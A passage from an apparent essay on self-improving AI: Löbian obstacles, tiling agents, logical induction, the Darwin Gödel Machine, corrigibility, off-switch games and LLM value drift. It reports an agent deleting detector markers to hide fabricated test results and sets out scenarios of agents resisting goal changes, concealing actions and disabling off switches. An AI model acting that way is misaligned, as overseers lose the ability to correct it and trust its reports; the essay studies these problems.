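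The argument works for any φ, so a theory that proved its own reliability about every statement would prove every statement, including 1 = 2. Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, reaches the same conclusion using the sentence "*T* does not prove this sentence". If *T* could prove that its proofs are reliable, it could prove that a proof of this sentence would make the sentence both true and false, and therefore that no such proof exists. That is what the sentence means, so *T* would have proved it, which is a contradiction.

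*T* may still be reliable. All its theorems may be true, and a stronger theory may be able to prove that they are.

### Why a careful agent can't approve its equal

Löb's theorem becomes a practical problem for an agent that must prove an action is safe before taking it. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) calls this the Löbian obstacle. Suppose agent A takes an action *b* only if the theory *T* proves safe(*b*), meaning that *b* is compatible with A's goal. Suppose also that A can build agent B, which follows the same rule but has a faster computer. Building B is an action, so A must first prove in *T* that building B is safe.

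1. A can read B's code and prove that B will take an action *b* only if *T* proves safe(*b*).
2. A can't check B's actions one by one, because B will meet situations that A hasn't foreseen and find plans that A hasn't thought of. A needs a general proof that whatever B does will be safe.
3. All A knows about B's future actions is that *T* will have proved them safe. To get from there to their actually being safe, A needs *T* to prove □safe(*b*) → safe(*b*) for every action *b*.
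4. By Löb's theorem, *T* would then prove safe(*b*) for every action *b*.

In the deleted-accounts example, *T* would prove that deleting anything is safe, including the accounts under legal hold, which would make it useless for deciding what to do. So if *T* is useful, A can't complete the proof and has to refuse to build B, even though B would be exactly as careful as A. The same problem arises if A plans to keep using *T* tomorrow and wants to prove that its decisions then will be safe.

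Löb's theorem is a problem for the Gödel machine too. Schmidhuber points out that a proof in favour of a rewrite also covers all the later rewrites it leads to, because the expected utility includes their effects. But the natural way to argue that those later rewrites will be good is to say that the machine will have proved them good, and Löb's theorem blocks that argument.

A could build a successor that relies on a weaker theory. Let *T*₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the axiom that everything *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ add the same axiom about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₂ can approve one that uses *T*₁, which can approve one that uses *T*₀. The agent that uses *T*₀ can't approve any successor that acts on proofs in *T*₀ or anything stronger. An agent that started with *T*₁₀₀ and rewrote itself every hour would reach *T*₀ in a little over four days. Each version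 could also prove less than the one before, although self-improvement is supposed to make an agent more capable.

Starting with a theory that contains all of these only delays the problem. An agent that uses it can approve a successor that uses *T*ₙ for any *n*, but it has to choose a particular *n*, and that number then falls with each later successor.

### Proofs that tile

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for agents that would approve building very similar agents with similar goals, which would in turn approve building similar agents. They called this tiling, after the way one tile repeats across a floor. They showed that technical methods can avoid the Löbian obstacle, but said that these methods only partly addressed the underlying puzzles about rational agents.

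One method adds an unspecified number κ to the theory. When an agent finds a proof that something is safe for κ steps, it can conclude only that the thing is safe for κ − 1 steps. Because the theory can't determine how large κ is, every generation can use the same axioms. But κ is still finite, so in effect the agents lose strength with each generation, as before.

Another method uses an endless sequence of theories in which each trusts the next. The sequence never runs out of theories, but it allows a failure called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button, but it doesn't matter when. Each day it proves that tomorrow's version of itself will make sure the button gets pressed, so it waits. Because every version does the same, the button never gets pressed, even though each version had a proof that it would be.

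Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, clarified what any solution would have to do but didn't find one. The name refers to the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who argued that people can't predict in detail what a much more intelligent being would do. An agent that could predict all its successor's actions would already be as capable as the successor, so an agent building a smarter successor has to judge it by general properties, such as what it is trying to achieve. An online entry, *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. She doesn't know what she will think, but she expects her thoughts to be aimed at winning. Fallenstein and Soares doubted that real agents would ever act entirely on formal proofs, but they studied proofs because they had no better formal model of an agent that reasons about a smarter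 successor.

### Trusting one's own probabilities

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to agents that reason with probabilities, but such agents have their own problems with self-reference. Let *G* be the sentence "the probability I assign to *G* is less than 0.5". An agent that knew its own probabilities exactly could not consistently assign *G* any probability. If it assigned less than 0.5, it would know that *G* was true and should assign 1. If it assigned 0.5 or more, it would know that *G* was false and should assign 0.

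Paul Christiano and colleagues (2013) found a way out by making the agent's self-knowledge very slightly imprecise. They proved that an agent can have consistent probabilities P that obey this rule for every sentence φ and any numbers *a* and *b*:

if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P(*a* < P(φ) < *b*) = 1

The agent is certain that its probability for *G* lies between 0.49 and 0.51, or within any narrower range around 0.5, but it can never determine whether it is exactly 0.5 or just below. This is nearly complete self-knowledge, but the system isn't computationally feasible, as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note in *Understanding Trust*. Self-knowledge is also different from self-trust, since an agent may know that it assigns 90% to something without having any reason to think 90% is right.

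*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) addresses a related gap in the standard theory of ideal learning. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, considers every environment that a computer program could produce. But no program can carry out the method exactly, so Solomonoff induction can't consider an environment that contains another predictor like itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the general problem that traditional theories treat an agent as if it stood outside its environment, when real agents are part of the world they reason about.

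Fallenstein and colleagues propose a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. Each question has the form "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than *p*?" If the probability is exactly *p*, the device may answer at random. Suppose a program queries the device about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.5, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Neither a definite yes nor a definite no can be right. But if the device answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly 0.5 and the random answer is allowed. With such a device, ideal agents can reason about one another and about themselves without contradiction. This shows that the idea is coherent, but not how to build anything, because no computer could fully implement the device.

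*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that could, in principle, run on a computer. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or disprove them. It works like a market in which the price of a statement is its probability and the traders are betting strategies that a computer can carry out efficiently. The reasoner sets prices so that no strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If it kept making the same recognisable mistake, some strategy could profit from it forever, so the reasoner must eventually stop making such mistakes.

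This reasoner, called a logical inductor, also comes to trust its future self. Roughly,

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > 0.95) ≥ 0.95

The left-hand side is the probability the inductor now gives to φ, conditional on later giving φ more than 95%. The result holds even if the inductor now considers φ unlikely. Löb's theorem prevents a theory from having much the same trust in its own proofs, but the inductor can trust its later probabilities because that trust is approximate. For example, let φ be the sentence "my later probability for φ will be less than 0.5". If the later probability is exactly 0.5, φ is false, so the inductor gives φ a very low probability conditional on that. Conditional only on the later probability being extremely close to 0.5, it gives φ about 0.5. The inductor generally trusts its later probabilities, but expects them to be wrong about a paradox like this one. *A Formal Approach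 to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this as giving the present reasoner access to its later beliefs with limited precision.

These guarantees apply only in the long run, and there is no useful limit on how long that might be. Demski and colleagues observe that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The trust also covers only beliefs, not decisions, so it doesn't settle whether an agent should let its successor act.

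### Recent work on tiling and trust

Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of decisions. An agent trusts its later self if, given the chance to modify it, the agent would not prefer to. Many agents fail this test. Suppose a being that can predict an agent perfectly will flip a fair coin. If it lands on heads, the being will ask the agent for $10. If it lands on tails, the being will give the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average (half of $100 minus half of $10). But after seeing heads, an agent that considers only the money still at stake will refuse to pay. Before the flip, such an agent would want to rewrite itself so that it pays.

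Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes the reason for this rewrite. It chooses the response to an observation *o* that the agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand:

π\*(*o*) = the action *a* that maximises E(*u* | π\*(*o*) = *a*)

Here π\* is the agent's policy, which gives its action for each observation, and the expectation E uses the agent's beliefs from before it saw anything. An agent that follows this rule pays the $10.

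In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. A simple tiling theorem shows that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its success depends only on how it behaves and not on, say, whether it is written in C++. Under that assumption, it can achieve anything self-modification would achieve by choosing to behave as the modified agent would. But this agent settles every decision in advance, so it never has to trust a later self to work anything out.

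A more interesting theorem concerns an agent that makes one decision at a time, as in the formula above. It doesn't know what it will do later, only that it will follow the same rule. Under strong assumptions, this agent also has no reason to modify itself. Each modification can change only one response to one observation. The agent must also estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They call their results sketches. To get more realistic results, they propose using a version of logical induction, but they haven't yet proved a tiling theorem for it.

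The expectations in these theorems are the agent's own beliefs, which may be mistaken. An agent that greatly overrates its future decisions could satisfy the assumptions and therefore not want to change itself. The theorems prove that an agent with certain beliefs won't want to change itself, but not that it would be right to stay the same.

Some researchers doubt that anyone needs to solve this problem in advance. *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* argues that people can delegate it to AI systems, because a system that reasons as well as a person can also judge a new design's reliability as well as a person. This is a good reason not to wait for perfect theorems before building anything, but it depends on the judging system already being trustworthy. If that system shares blind spots with the design it is judging, or if people can't tell good safety research from bad, delegating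 the problem could hide it.

### Replacing proof with tests

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that in practice nobody can prove that a change to an AI system will help. For instance, a new testing tool might seem certain to benefit a coding agent, but it could confuse the model the agent runs on. Their system therefore makes the change and measures what happens instead of requiring proof.

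It starts with one coding agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round has five steps.

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at test problems and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent edits its own code to add the feature, which creates a new agent.
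4. The new agent attempts 10 coding problems, then more if it does well.
5. If the new agent still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

Changing an agent's code is itself a programming task, so Zhang and colleagues expected agents that got better at programming to also get better at improving themselves. The language model stayed the same, and only the prompts and the software around the model changed.

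After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One useful change let agents replace a particular piece of text instead of rewriting a whole file. Another let an agent try a problem several times and have a model choose the best attempt.

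Keeping lower-scoring agents improved the results. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored worse than their parents. When the researchers kept only the latest working agent, a bad change made further progress harder, and the results were worse. The results were also worse when the original agent made all the modifications, which suggests that the agents had become better at improving agents.

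Much of the improvement carried over to other settings. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the earlier model, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the one that had evolved there. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot improved only slightly on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models need less elaborate software around them on such benchmarks, so the gains might be smaller today.

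The Polyglot results also show a drawback of selecting agents by score. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 problems used during the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent scored almost the same on both, 14.0% and 14.2%, so the 50 problems weren't easier for it. About 7 of the 24 points gained on the sample disappeared on the full set, probably because the search had selected agents that suited those 50 problems.

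### The agent that removed the detector

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to reduce one kind of false report. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prompt contained a long record of earlier work, the model sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text without running the command. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none of them.

To detect this, the researchers had the agents' software add markers to the record whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in text the model had written itself, the model was imitating a tool's output. An agent received up to 1 point for avoiding such imitations, and up to 1 more for using tools every time it called the model. The agents couldn't see the scoring code and were instructed not to change the markers.

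Over 150 rounds, one line of agents improved without cheating and reached a score of 1.67. Another agent reached the maximum of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that added the markers the detector looked for, so the model could go on inventing results undetected. If the researchers had picked the highest-scoring agent without reading its code, they would have chosen this one. They report that hiding the scoring code from agents made such cheating less common but didn't eliminate it.

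This is another example of Goodhart's law, but here the agent could edit part of the evaluation system instead of having to find an output that the evaluator overrated. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving such systems a component that can evaluate and halt the rest, and that the agent can't modify.

### Later self-improving systems

Several newer systems let agents change more of themselves or select among agents differently. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of all of an agent's descendants, since an agent with a modest score may be a good starting point for later improvements. This is closer to what the original Gödel machine was meant to calculate. Live-SWE-Agent modifies its own tools while working on a problem, without a separate period of evolution.

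The Darwin Gödel Machine had fixed rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents (2026) and the slightly earlier Gödel Agent also make the procedure for modifying agents editable. This freedom may lead to better agents, but it leaves less of the system fixed for experimenters to rely on. The marker case shows that access to one logging function can be enough to defeat a test.

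*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes a standard of evidence between a proof and a benchmark score. Its system, SEA, accepts a modification only if it passes a statistical test that remains valid however often someone checks the results. All the tests share a fixed error budget. Without one, a system that tried 100 useless changes, each with a 5% chance of wrongly passing its test, would accept about five. If the system instead allowed a 2.5% chance of error for the first change, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous chance for each one after that, its chance of ever accepting a useless change would stay below 5%.

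SEA keeps the underlying model frozen and changes only a small add-on and the surrounding software. The paper acknowledges that tests like these can only select among behaviours the frozen model already produces. Sharpening has the same limit. A statistical guarantee also covers only the quantity the test measures, so an agent that had removed the markers would pass any number of repeated trials.

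### Trust relative to a goal

Schmidhuber's theorem holds for any utility function someone can write down formally. Suppose an engineer has a Gödel machine delete inactive accounts and defines utility as the number deleted per hour. If the deletion script spends time checking each account for a legal hold, the machine might well prove that removing the check would increase utility, and then remove it. The proof would be correct. A Gödel machine whose utility was the score from the marker test could likewise prove that deleting the markers was an improvement, a change the Darwin Gödel Machine found by trial and error.

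The same is true of the other results. Tiling agents approve successors that share their goals, whatever those goals are, and a logical inductor's trust in its later beliefs has no bearing on what anyone should do with them. Demski and colleagues distinguish an AI system's trust in its successor from a person's trust in an AI system. Theorems about trust in successors could help preserve a safety property that people have already chosen and described correctly. Demski and colleagues suggest that a person's trust in an AI system may be even more important, since it includes working out which properties are worth preserving.

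An engineer could try to close the gap by defining utility as doing what the administrator intends. To prove anything about her intentions, the machine would need axioms that connect them to things it can observe, such as the wording of her request. If one axiom equated what she wants with what she asks for, the machine could prove that she wanted the accounts under legal hold deleted.

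## Does reflection correct an agent's goals or entrench them?

An agent is reflectively stable if, on examining its own goals and reasoning, it would choose to keep them. This is desirable if its goals are right, but if they are mistaken, more reflection won't correct them, and the agent may resist people who try to. For example, if an engineer caught the Gödel machine deleting evidence and tried to give it a better goal, the machine might prevent the change.

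### Judging a new goal by the old one

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his talk on the paper, gives an example in which an arsonist tries to turn a book-loving agent into a book burner. The change would affect everything the agent did afterwards. Since the agent still loves books when it decides whether to accept the change, it has every reason to refuse.

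Suppose the deletion machine will come across 1,000 inactive accounts over the next year, 50 of them under legal hold. Goal A gives it one point for every account it deletes. Goal B gives it one point for each deleted account that isn't under hold and takes away 100 points for each one that is. The machine will delete all 1,000 accounts with goal A and 950 with goal B.

| | Points by goal A | Points by goal B |
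|---|---|---|
| Keep goal A | 1,000 | −4,050 |
| Change to goal B | 950 | 950 |

A machine with goal A accepts a change only if

E[*U*_A | change] > E[*U*_A | keep]

The machine compares 950 with 1,000 and refuses the change. The engineer's reason for wanting the change is in the right-hand column, which the machine doesn't use. A machine that already had goal B would compare −4,050 with 950 and refuse to change to goal A, so the same reasoning protects a goal whether it is right or wrong.

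Explaining the mistake to the machine wouldn't help. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out that an agent may be intelligent enough to realise its programmers intended a different goal and still have an incentive to stop them from installing it. If the machine learns that the engineer meant goal B, it also learns that she will probably intervene, which gives it a reason to hide the deletions from her.

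Omohundro describes three exceptions, the most realistic of which is an agent that adopts a desire for revenge, and lets others know, to deter attacks. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a system may accept a new goal if the alternative is much worse for its present goal. Suppose the engineer will try to switch the machine off if it refuses goal B, and that it deletes nothing once it is off. If the machine estimates that she will succeed with probability *p*, refusing is worth 1,000(1 − *p*) points, so it should accept whenever *p* is above 5%. A machine that was confident it could block the off switch would not have this reason to accept.

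The argument assumes an agent with one settled utility function that can foresee the effects of a change and act to prevent it. Omohundro expects agents to become like this because inconsistent preferences waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could spend all its money travelling in circles. This gives an agent a reason to make its preferences consistent, but many sets of preferences are consistent, and this reason doesn't favour the one its designers wanted. An agent that wants to keep its goal may also fail to do so. Because of the Löbian obstacle, it may be unable to prove that its successor will pursue the goal safely.

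### Building an agent that accepts correction

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. It must let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage. It should also make sure any new agents it builds are corrigible.

They studied a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent pursues its normal goal unless someone presses the button, in which case it earns a reward *c* for shutting down. Choosing *c* is difficult. Suppose normal operation is worth 1,000 points and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent can give up 100 points of normal operation either to conceal its behaviour and lower that chance to 10%, or to misbehave conspicuously and raise it to 90%.

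| Reward for shutting down | Behave normally | Conceal | Provoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 810 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 910 | 990 |
| 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,110 | 2,790 |

If the reward for being shut down is too low, the agent hides what it is doing. If it is too high, the agent tries to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing something harmful. A reward of 1,000 makes the agent indifferent to whether the shutdown button is pressed, so it has no reason to spend resources on either kind of manipulation. This approach is called utility indifference.

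However, an agent that is indifferent to whether anyone presses its shutdown button may also have no reason to repair the button if it breaks. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements. They also rejected adding penalties for deception, because the agent would still have a motive to mislead its programmers and would look for ways to do so that the penalties didn't cover.

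### Values that revise other values

People sometimes change their values by thinking about them. In a 1971 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are about what to want. A smoker who wishes she didn't crave cigarettes would take a pill that removed the craving, although the craving itself gives her no reason to.

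John Rawls described a similar process for moral beliefs in *A Theory of Justice*, published the same year. Someone starts with general principles and judgements about particular cases, and finds that they conflict. She can revise any of them. She might give up a judgement because it conflicts with a principle she trusts, or amend a principle because it has an unacceptable result. She continues until they fit together, a state that Rawls called reflective equilibrium.

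None of this contradicts the payoff argument, since the smoker also judges the pill by values she already has. She has several values, though, and some of them are about her other values. Goal A contains nothing that could count against itself. An agent with a richer set of values might reject some of those values on reflection, and its designers might be pleased that it did.

Coherence alone won't lead the agent to what people want. Suppose a deletion agent wants to clear out old accounts quickly and preserve evidence. These goals conflict whenever an old account is under hold. The agent could decide that speed doesn't matter for such accounts, or that records nobody has opened for two years don't count as evidence. Either decision would remove the conflict. The philosopher Richard Brandt raised this kind of objection to Rawls's method, arguing that making beliefs fit together is no reason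 to trust them unless some of them were credible to begin with.

For reflection to bring an agent closer to human intent, the agent would need at least three things that coherence doesn't provide. It would need to want to have the goals people intend it to have. It would have to let people's judgements about particular cases count against its own principles, so that it could abandon a general rule about old records if the administrator said one account should have stayed. It would also need a roughly correct idea of what counts as a person's judgement, or it would interpret her remarks to suit the values it already had. Such an agent would treat its present goal as a guess about what people want.

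### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this idea into a small mathematical model. A robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to a person. It wants to do what is good for her but doesn't know *U*. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off. A rational person who knows *U* lets the robot act exactly when *U* is at least zero, so waiting is worth

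E[max(*U*, 0)]

which is never less than the better of E[*U*] and 0. If the robot thinks *U* could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. Being switched off is then useful to the robot, because it happens only when the action would have been bad.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and it thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value between −40 and 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, Alice has a 60% chance of approving, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30, or 18.

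Neth then supposes that Alice's answer is misleading with a small probability ε. She might mishear the question, lie, or deceive herself about what she wants. For a more confident robot, which puts the value between −10 and 90, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε and booking at once is worth 40, so the robot should book without asking if ε is above about 1.2%. The same calculation gives the other rows here.

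| Robot's range for *U* | Book at once | Ask, if answers are reliable | Error rate above which asking is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| 10 to 110 | 60 | 60 | 0% |

The off switch is therefore safest when the robot is very unsure and least safe when it is confident. Confidence is harmless if the robot is right, but the off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to get the robot's beliefs about people exactly right. Neth argues that once answers can mislead, whether the robot defers does depend on those beliefs.

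Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. They also think a robot shouldn't always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the person is only partly rational, a robot will keep its off switch only if it has some uncertainty, and even then it may not.

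The person also has to understand what she is approving. The original game assumes that she knows the value of the action, whereas *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) allows each side to know only part of the situation. If the deletion agent asked the administrator to approve the removal of 412 inactive accounts, she would probably say yes, but she would be much more likely to object if it listed the former employees' accounts among them.

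### When the agent has nothing left to learn

In the hotel example, the robot gains 8 points by asking when it is very unsure, half a point when it is fairly confident, and nothing once it is certain. Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to relying on uncertainty because this incentive to ask disappears as the agent learns. An agent that has learned all it can about what people want, by its own standards of evidence, has no further reason to defer to them. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, adds that an agent that foresees this may stop deferring long before it has finished learning.

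Suppose an agent manages a company's records, and the company moves to switch it off. The agent concludes that its current goal is wrong and that the company must want either maximum privacy or maximum preservation, each equally likely. The payoffs below are invented, but the options follow those in the entry.

| Option | Value if privacy is right | Value if preservation is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
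| Pursue privacy | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Pursue preservation | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Compromise | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Shut down and let people manage the records | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which is right, then pursue it | 95 | 95 | 95 |

With only the first four options, the agent shuts down because people, though less efficient, know which goal is right. The fifth option removes that advantage. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged this possibility. Their robot can learn about the person only by seeing whether she uses the switch. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

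If the agent does find out what the company wants, the fifth option may be the best one for everybody. But the agent could learn the wrong thing and be certain of it. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent whose task is to maximise people's internal satisfaction by whatever means produce it. Its programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The agent is uncertain and eager to learn, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it resists any attempt to stop it from drugging them. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post on the dispute, gives a similar example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour.

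Both agents are uncertain about a detail but take a mistaken assumption for granted. More evidence resolves their uncertainty about the detail without correcting the assumption. This could happen even to an agent that observes people very carefully, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that an agent can't learn all its assumptions about people by watching them.

Defenders of uncertainty reply that the objection is about bad starting assumptions. If the agent initially gives the true goal some probability and interprets the evidence correctly, it will resist shutdown only when shutdown would be a mistake. This is a fair description of the problem, and Arbital largely agrees, noting that designers who could specify such an agent wouldn't need it to be corrigible. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can specify one. Corrigibility was supposed to protect against wrong starting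 assumptions, but under this reply it does so only if those assumptions are right.

A more practical reply is that an agent may still have much to learn about its goal for a long time, possibly including the years when developers most need to correct it. In the forum discussion *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a participant who doesn't find fully updated deference very compelling still accepts that uncertainty makes a difference only while there is more to learn about the goal. The reply therefore wouldn't help with the paperclip agent, which could settle the question of colour quickly.

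Some loss of deference may also be worth accepting. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, Milli and colleagues showed that when people make mistakes, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions. The administrator would agree, since she wanted the agent to disregard part of what she said. But she would want it to do so by keeping accounts she might need, which is easy to reverse, not by disabling her access to the off switch.

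Arbital suggests that an agent may need to believe that its reasoning about its goals will go wrong even after allowing for error. People who try to switch off a machine often believe this about it. Nobody has found a satisfactory way to build this belief into an agent, because an agent that receives evidence of a flaw normally corrects for it and then trusts the corrected conclusion.

### Language models that examine their values

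Training gives a language model a collection of tendencies, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, rather than an explicit utility function to protect. These tendencies can conflict in unusual cases. Some AI safety researchers have argued on online forums that this makes the model's good behaviour fragile. They call a system unreflectively aligned if it behaves as intended only while it doesn't examine its goals.

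An agent on a long task sometimes has to step back from a method that isn't working, return to its larger goal, and choose another method. This habit is useful at every level of a task, so training may make it very general. The agent might eventually step back from the user's request and ask why it follows requests at all. If it then found that its values conflicted and tried to make them consistent, it would have to change some of them, and the result might surprise its developers. People who try to turn their moral intuitions into a consistent system can also reach conclusions that shock everybody else.

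In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) tested whether leading models of the time stepped back to reconsider their priorities when doing so would change them, and whether their preferences were unstable. Both are warning signs that a model's goals could change. Larger and more capable models showed more of both. The tests were preliminary, and they didn't show that reflection had changed any model's goals.

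Every step of the argument could fail. People often work competently for years without asking whether their careers are worth pursuing, so an agent may become skilled at long tasks without examining its highest goals much. Thinking about a goal also doesn't necessarily change it, just as someone who questions the point of thirst stays thirsty. But hunger strikers act against a strong drive because of something they have concluded, so a drive that survives reflection may still no longer determine behaviour.

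The most direct recent experiment found that the models' values were stable. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) describes 54 runs in which six models repeatedly revised their own prompts, in some cases more than 100 times. Honesty, clarity and curiosity were present from the first revision and appeared in most runs for every model. No model adopted values oriented towards deception or harm. Runs in which the models had complete freedom settled down most often.

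This is mildly reassuring, but it is evidence only about what models write about themselves. GPT-4o kept using the same words for its values through more than 100 revisions, and a blinded judge couldn't tell its changed prompts from the earlier ones. A model can keep rewording a description without examining anything. The models also started with values their developers had chosen, so the experiment doesn't show whether reflection finds good values or preserves whatever values were already there.

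Bell and colleagues deliberately replaced Reflect's principle of harmlessness with one of harmfulness and ran it on 500 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The model's tone became more combative, but when the researchers read the responses, they found that it still hadn't complied with the truly harmful requests. Its earlier training outweighed the principles it was supposed to be revising towards, so reflection preserved the model's existing behaviour on those requests. That was fortunate here, but the same resistance would have been a problem if the training had been at fault and the principles had been the correction.

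Goals can also shift without any reflection. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in language model agents, gave agents a goal and then had them work on an instrumental one, in interactions that ran to more than 140,000 tokens. The longer the agents worked on the instrumental goal, the more their stated goals at the end differed from the original. These statements generally matched the agents' behaviour, which makes stated values somewhat better evidence than they might seem, at least for goals this concrete.

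Ordinary conversation seems to have less effect. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) had models play people with assigned values through repeated conversations, and compared each character's position in the first two conversations with its position over all of them. By the stricter of two measures, 1.9% of GPT-4o's characters drifted, as did 6.4% of those played by Gemma-4-E4B, the least stable model. But characters meant to be balanced between two sets of values often leaned towards one of them, and a character can hold the wrong values from the beginning without ever drifting.

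None of these experiments took a model with a known flaw in its values, had it examine those values at length, and then checked its behaviour. Such a test could compare a model that reflects alone with one that also receives people's judgements about particular cases. If only the second model moved towards the intended values, the improvement would have come from people's judgements and not from reflection alone.

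## What must come from outside the system?

Outside information is evidence that wasn't already available to the generator and evaluator. It includes test runs, measurements and people's judgements about particular cases. A second model is often used as a substitute for all of them. They can't replace one another, because they are used to answer different questions.

| Source | What it can reveal | Use in the deleted-accounts example | What it leaves open |
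|---|---|---|---|
| Program run or test | Faults against a specification | A trial on accounts with known dates exposes the date error | Conditions nobody thought to test |
| Measurement or lookup | Facts | The company's register of legal holds shows which accounts to check | What the user wants done about the facts |
| The user | Intent | The administrator says that she wants to keep accounts under hold | Facts she has wrong, and wishes she hasn't thought about |
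| A different model | Errors the first model missed | It may notice that the script compares dates as text | Anything about this user that neither model knows |

A test needs an expected result, which may come from the same model that wrote the program. If that model mixed up the dates in the program, it might repeat the mistake in the test, which would then pass when the wrong accounts were deleted. Running the program would still produce new evidence, such as a crash or a surprisingly long list of deletions.

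The line between facts and intent isn't sharp, because looking up a fact can settle what someone wants when nearly everyone would want the same thing in that situation. If the agent found the former employees' accounts in the register of legal holds, it could safely conclude that the administrator wanted to keep them, since hardly anyone wants to destroy evidence a court may ask for. A model from a second company would still need access to the register to reach that conclusion.

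People can also be the wrong source for a missing detail. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant, and all four users answered 2025 or 2026. The website only had data for 2024, so all four attempts failed. The agent would have done better to check the website first.

### Corrections from users

Users often correct a chatbot in passing, for example by repeating a date it got wrong. Earlier research had found these remarks too noisy to be much use for improving models. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the remarks are useful but that automated judges fail to recognise the resulting improvements.

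The experiment began with a strong model's answers to 500 hard questions on subjects such as programming, maths and logic. Gemini 3 Flash wrote four faulty versions of each answer, 2,000 in all, planting an error in a different way each time. It might reverse a cause and its effect, swap a name or number, reverse a condition, or leave out a crucial detail. In one example, it shortened a database command for deleting inactive users so that the command deleted every user. It also wrote a short correction for each error, in the casual style a user might type. Gemini 3 Flash and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then each revised the faulty answers once with the correction and once without it.

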